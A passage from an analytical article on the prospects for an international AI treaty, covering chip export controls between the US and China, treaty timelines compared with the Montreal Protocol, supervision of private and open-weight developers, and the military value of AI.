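However, the United States is using the same bottleneck against China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few because it was building its own supply. That week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. These restrictions encourage China to build factories that a treaty built around TSMC would not cover. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, there is still time to agree on tracking.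 But China would want something in return, and the Americans kept export controls out of their September proposal.

### Treaties that move more slowly than the technology

The ozone treaties were fast by diplomatic standards, but the Montreal Protocol still took effect almost four years after governments adopted the Vienna Convention. If governments adopted an AI framework on 1 January 2028 and followed the same timetable, the first limits would take effect in October 2031. That delay would be more than six times as long as the current American lead over China in AI.

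Supporters reply that the main treaty can be general, with technical limits in annexes that members update. This has worked for ozone, plastic waste and the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed. Annexes would not fully solve the problem for AI. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds the parties about six months after they agree on it, which is longer than the four months Finke would give a state to leave the treaty. American courts may also resist. In 2006 a US appeals court held that some later decisions by the protocol's parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The decisions were not formal adjustments, but the judges were uneasy about letting an international body write domestic law.

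The growth of satellite operations also made the rules on orbital debris outdated, and the FCC eventually shortened the deadline for deorbiting satellites after their missions from 25 years to five. The problem is more severe for AI, because a limit could become obsolete before it takes effect. Duties to report incidents or admit inspectors would stay useful longer than a computing-power threshold.

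### Private developers

The weakest objection is that companies, not governments, build nearly all frontier models. Companies also made CFCs, pesticides and many satellites, which binding treaties now cover. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise private operators, and an AI treaty could do the same. Regulators would have few frontier developers to supervise.

Those developers want different things. OpenAI's leaders proposed international inspections in 2023, and the company signed the November declaration. Anthropic also signed, but it has supported strict controls on chip exports to China, which could make a joint treaty harder to negotiate. Google and Meta did not sign. Even companies that favour a treaty in principle may oppose a cap that leaves expensive data centres idle.

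Some developers also publish their models' weights. A regulator can ground a satellite fleet or close a chemical plant, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Rules for such models would have to apply before release. Abiri argues in Caixin that the US–China dialogue should next address what developers must do before release.

### Military value

Governments have rarely given up weapons they considered useful. The superpowers kept nuclear weapons out of orbit because ground-based missiles worked better, and they have never agreed on binding limits for cyber operations. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, but it is only a partial exception because it has no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining.

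Bessent's comments in November show how strong this objection is. He called American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. On that view, a cap would weaken American defences even if China also observed it, because the United States could no longer extend its lead.

Finke replies that governments accept burdensome limits when they fear the alternative enough. Fear of nuclear war persuaded many states to admit IAEA inspectors. But the nuclear treaty let five powers keep their weapons, so the leading nuclear states were not the ones that gave up the most. A cap on frontier AI would restrict the leaders in AI the most.

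AI is also harder to divide into civilian and military parts. The treaties on cybercrime and personal data could exempt national security because police files and intelligence operations are usually separate. The same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and search for weaknesses in a power grid, so exempting military models from a training limit would create a loophole that any developer with a defence contract could try to use. The pledge Bessent described avoids this problem by restricting how armed forces use AI, whatever model they have, but other countries would struggle to check whether a person had really approved an attack.
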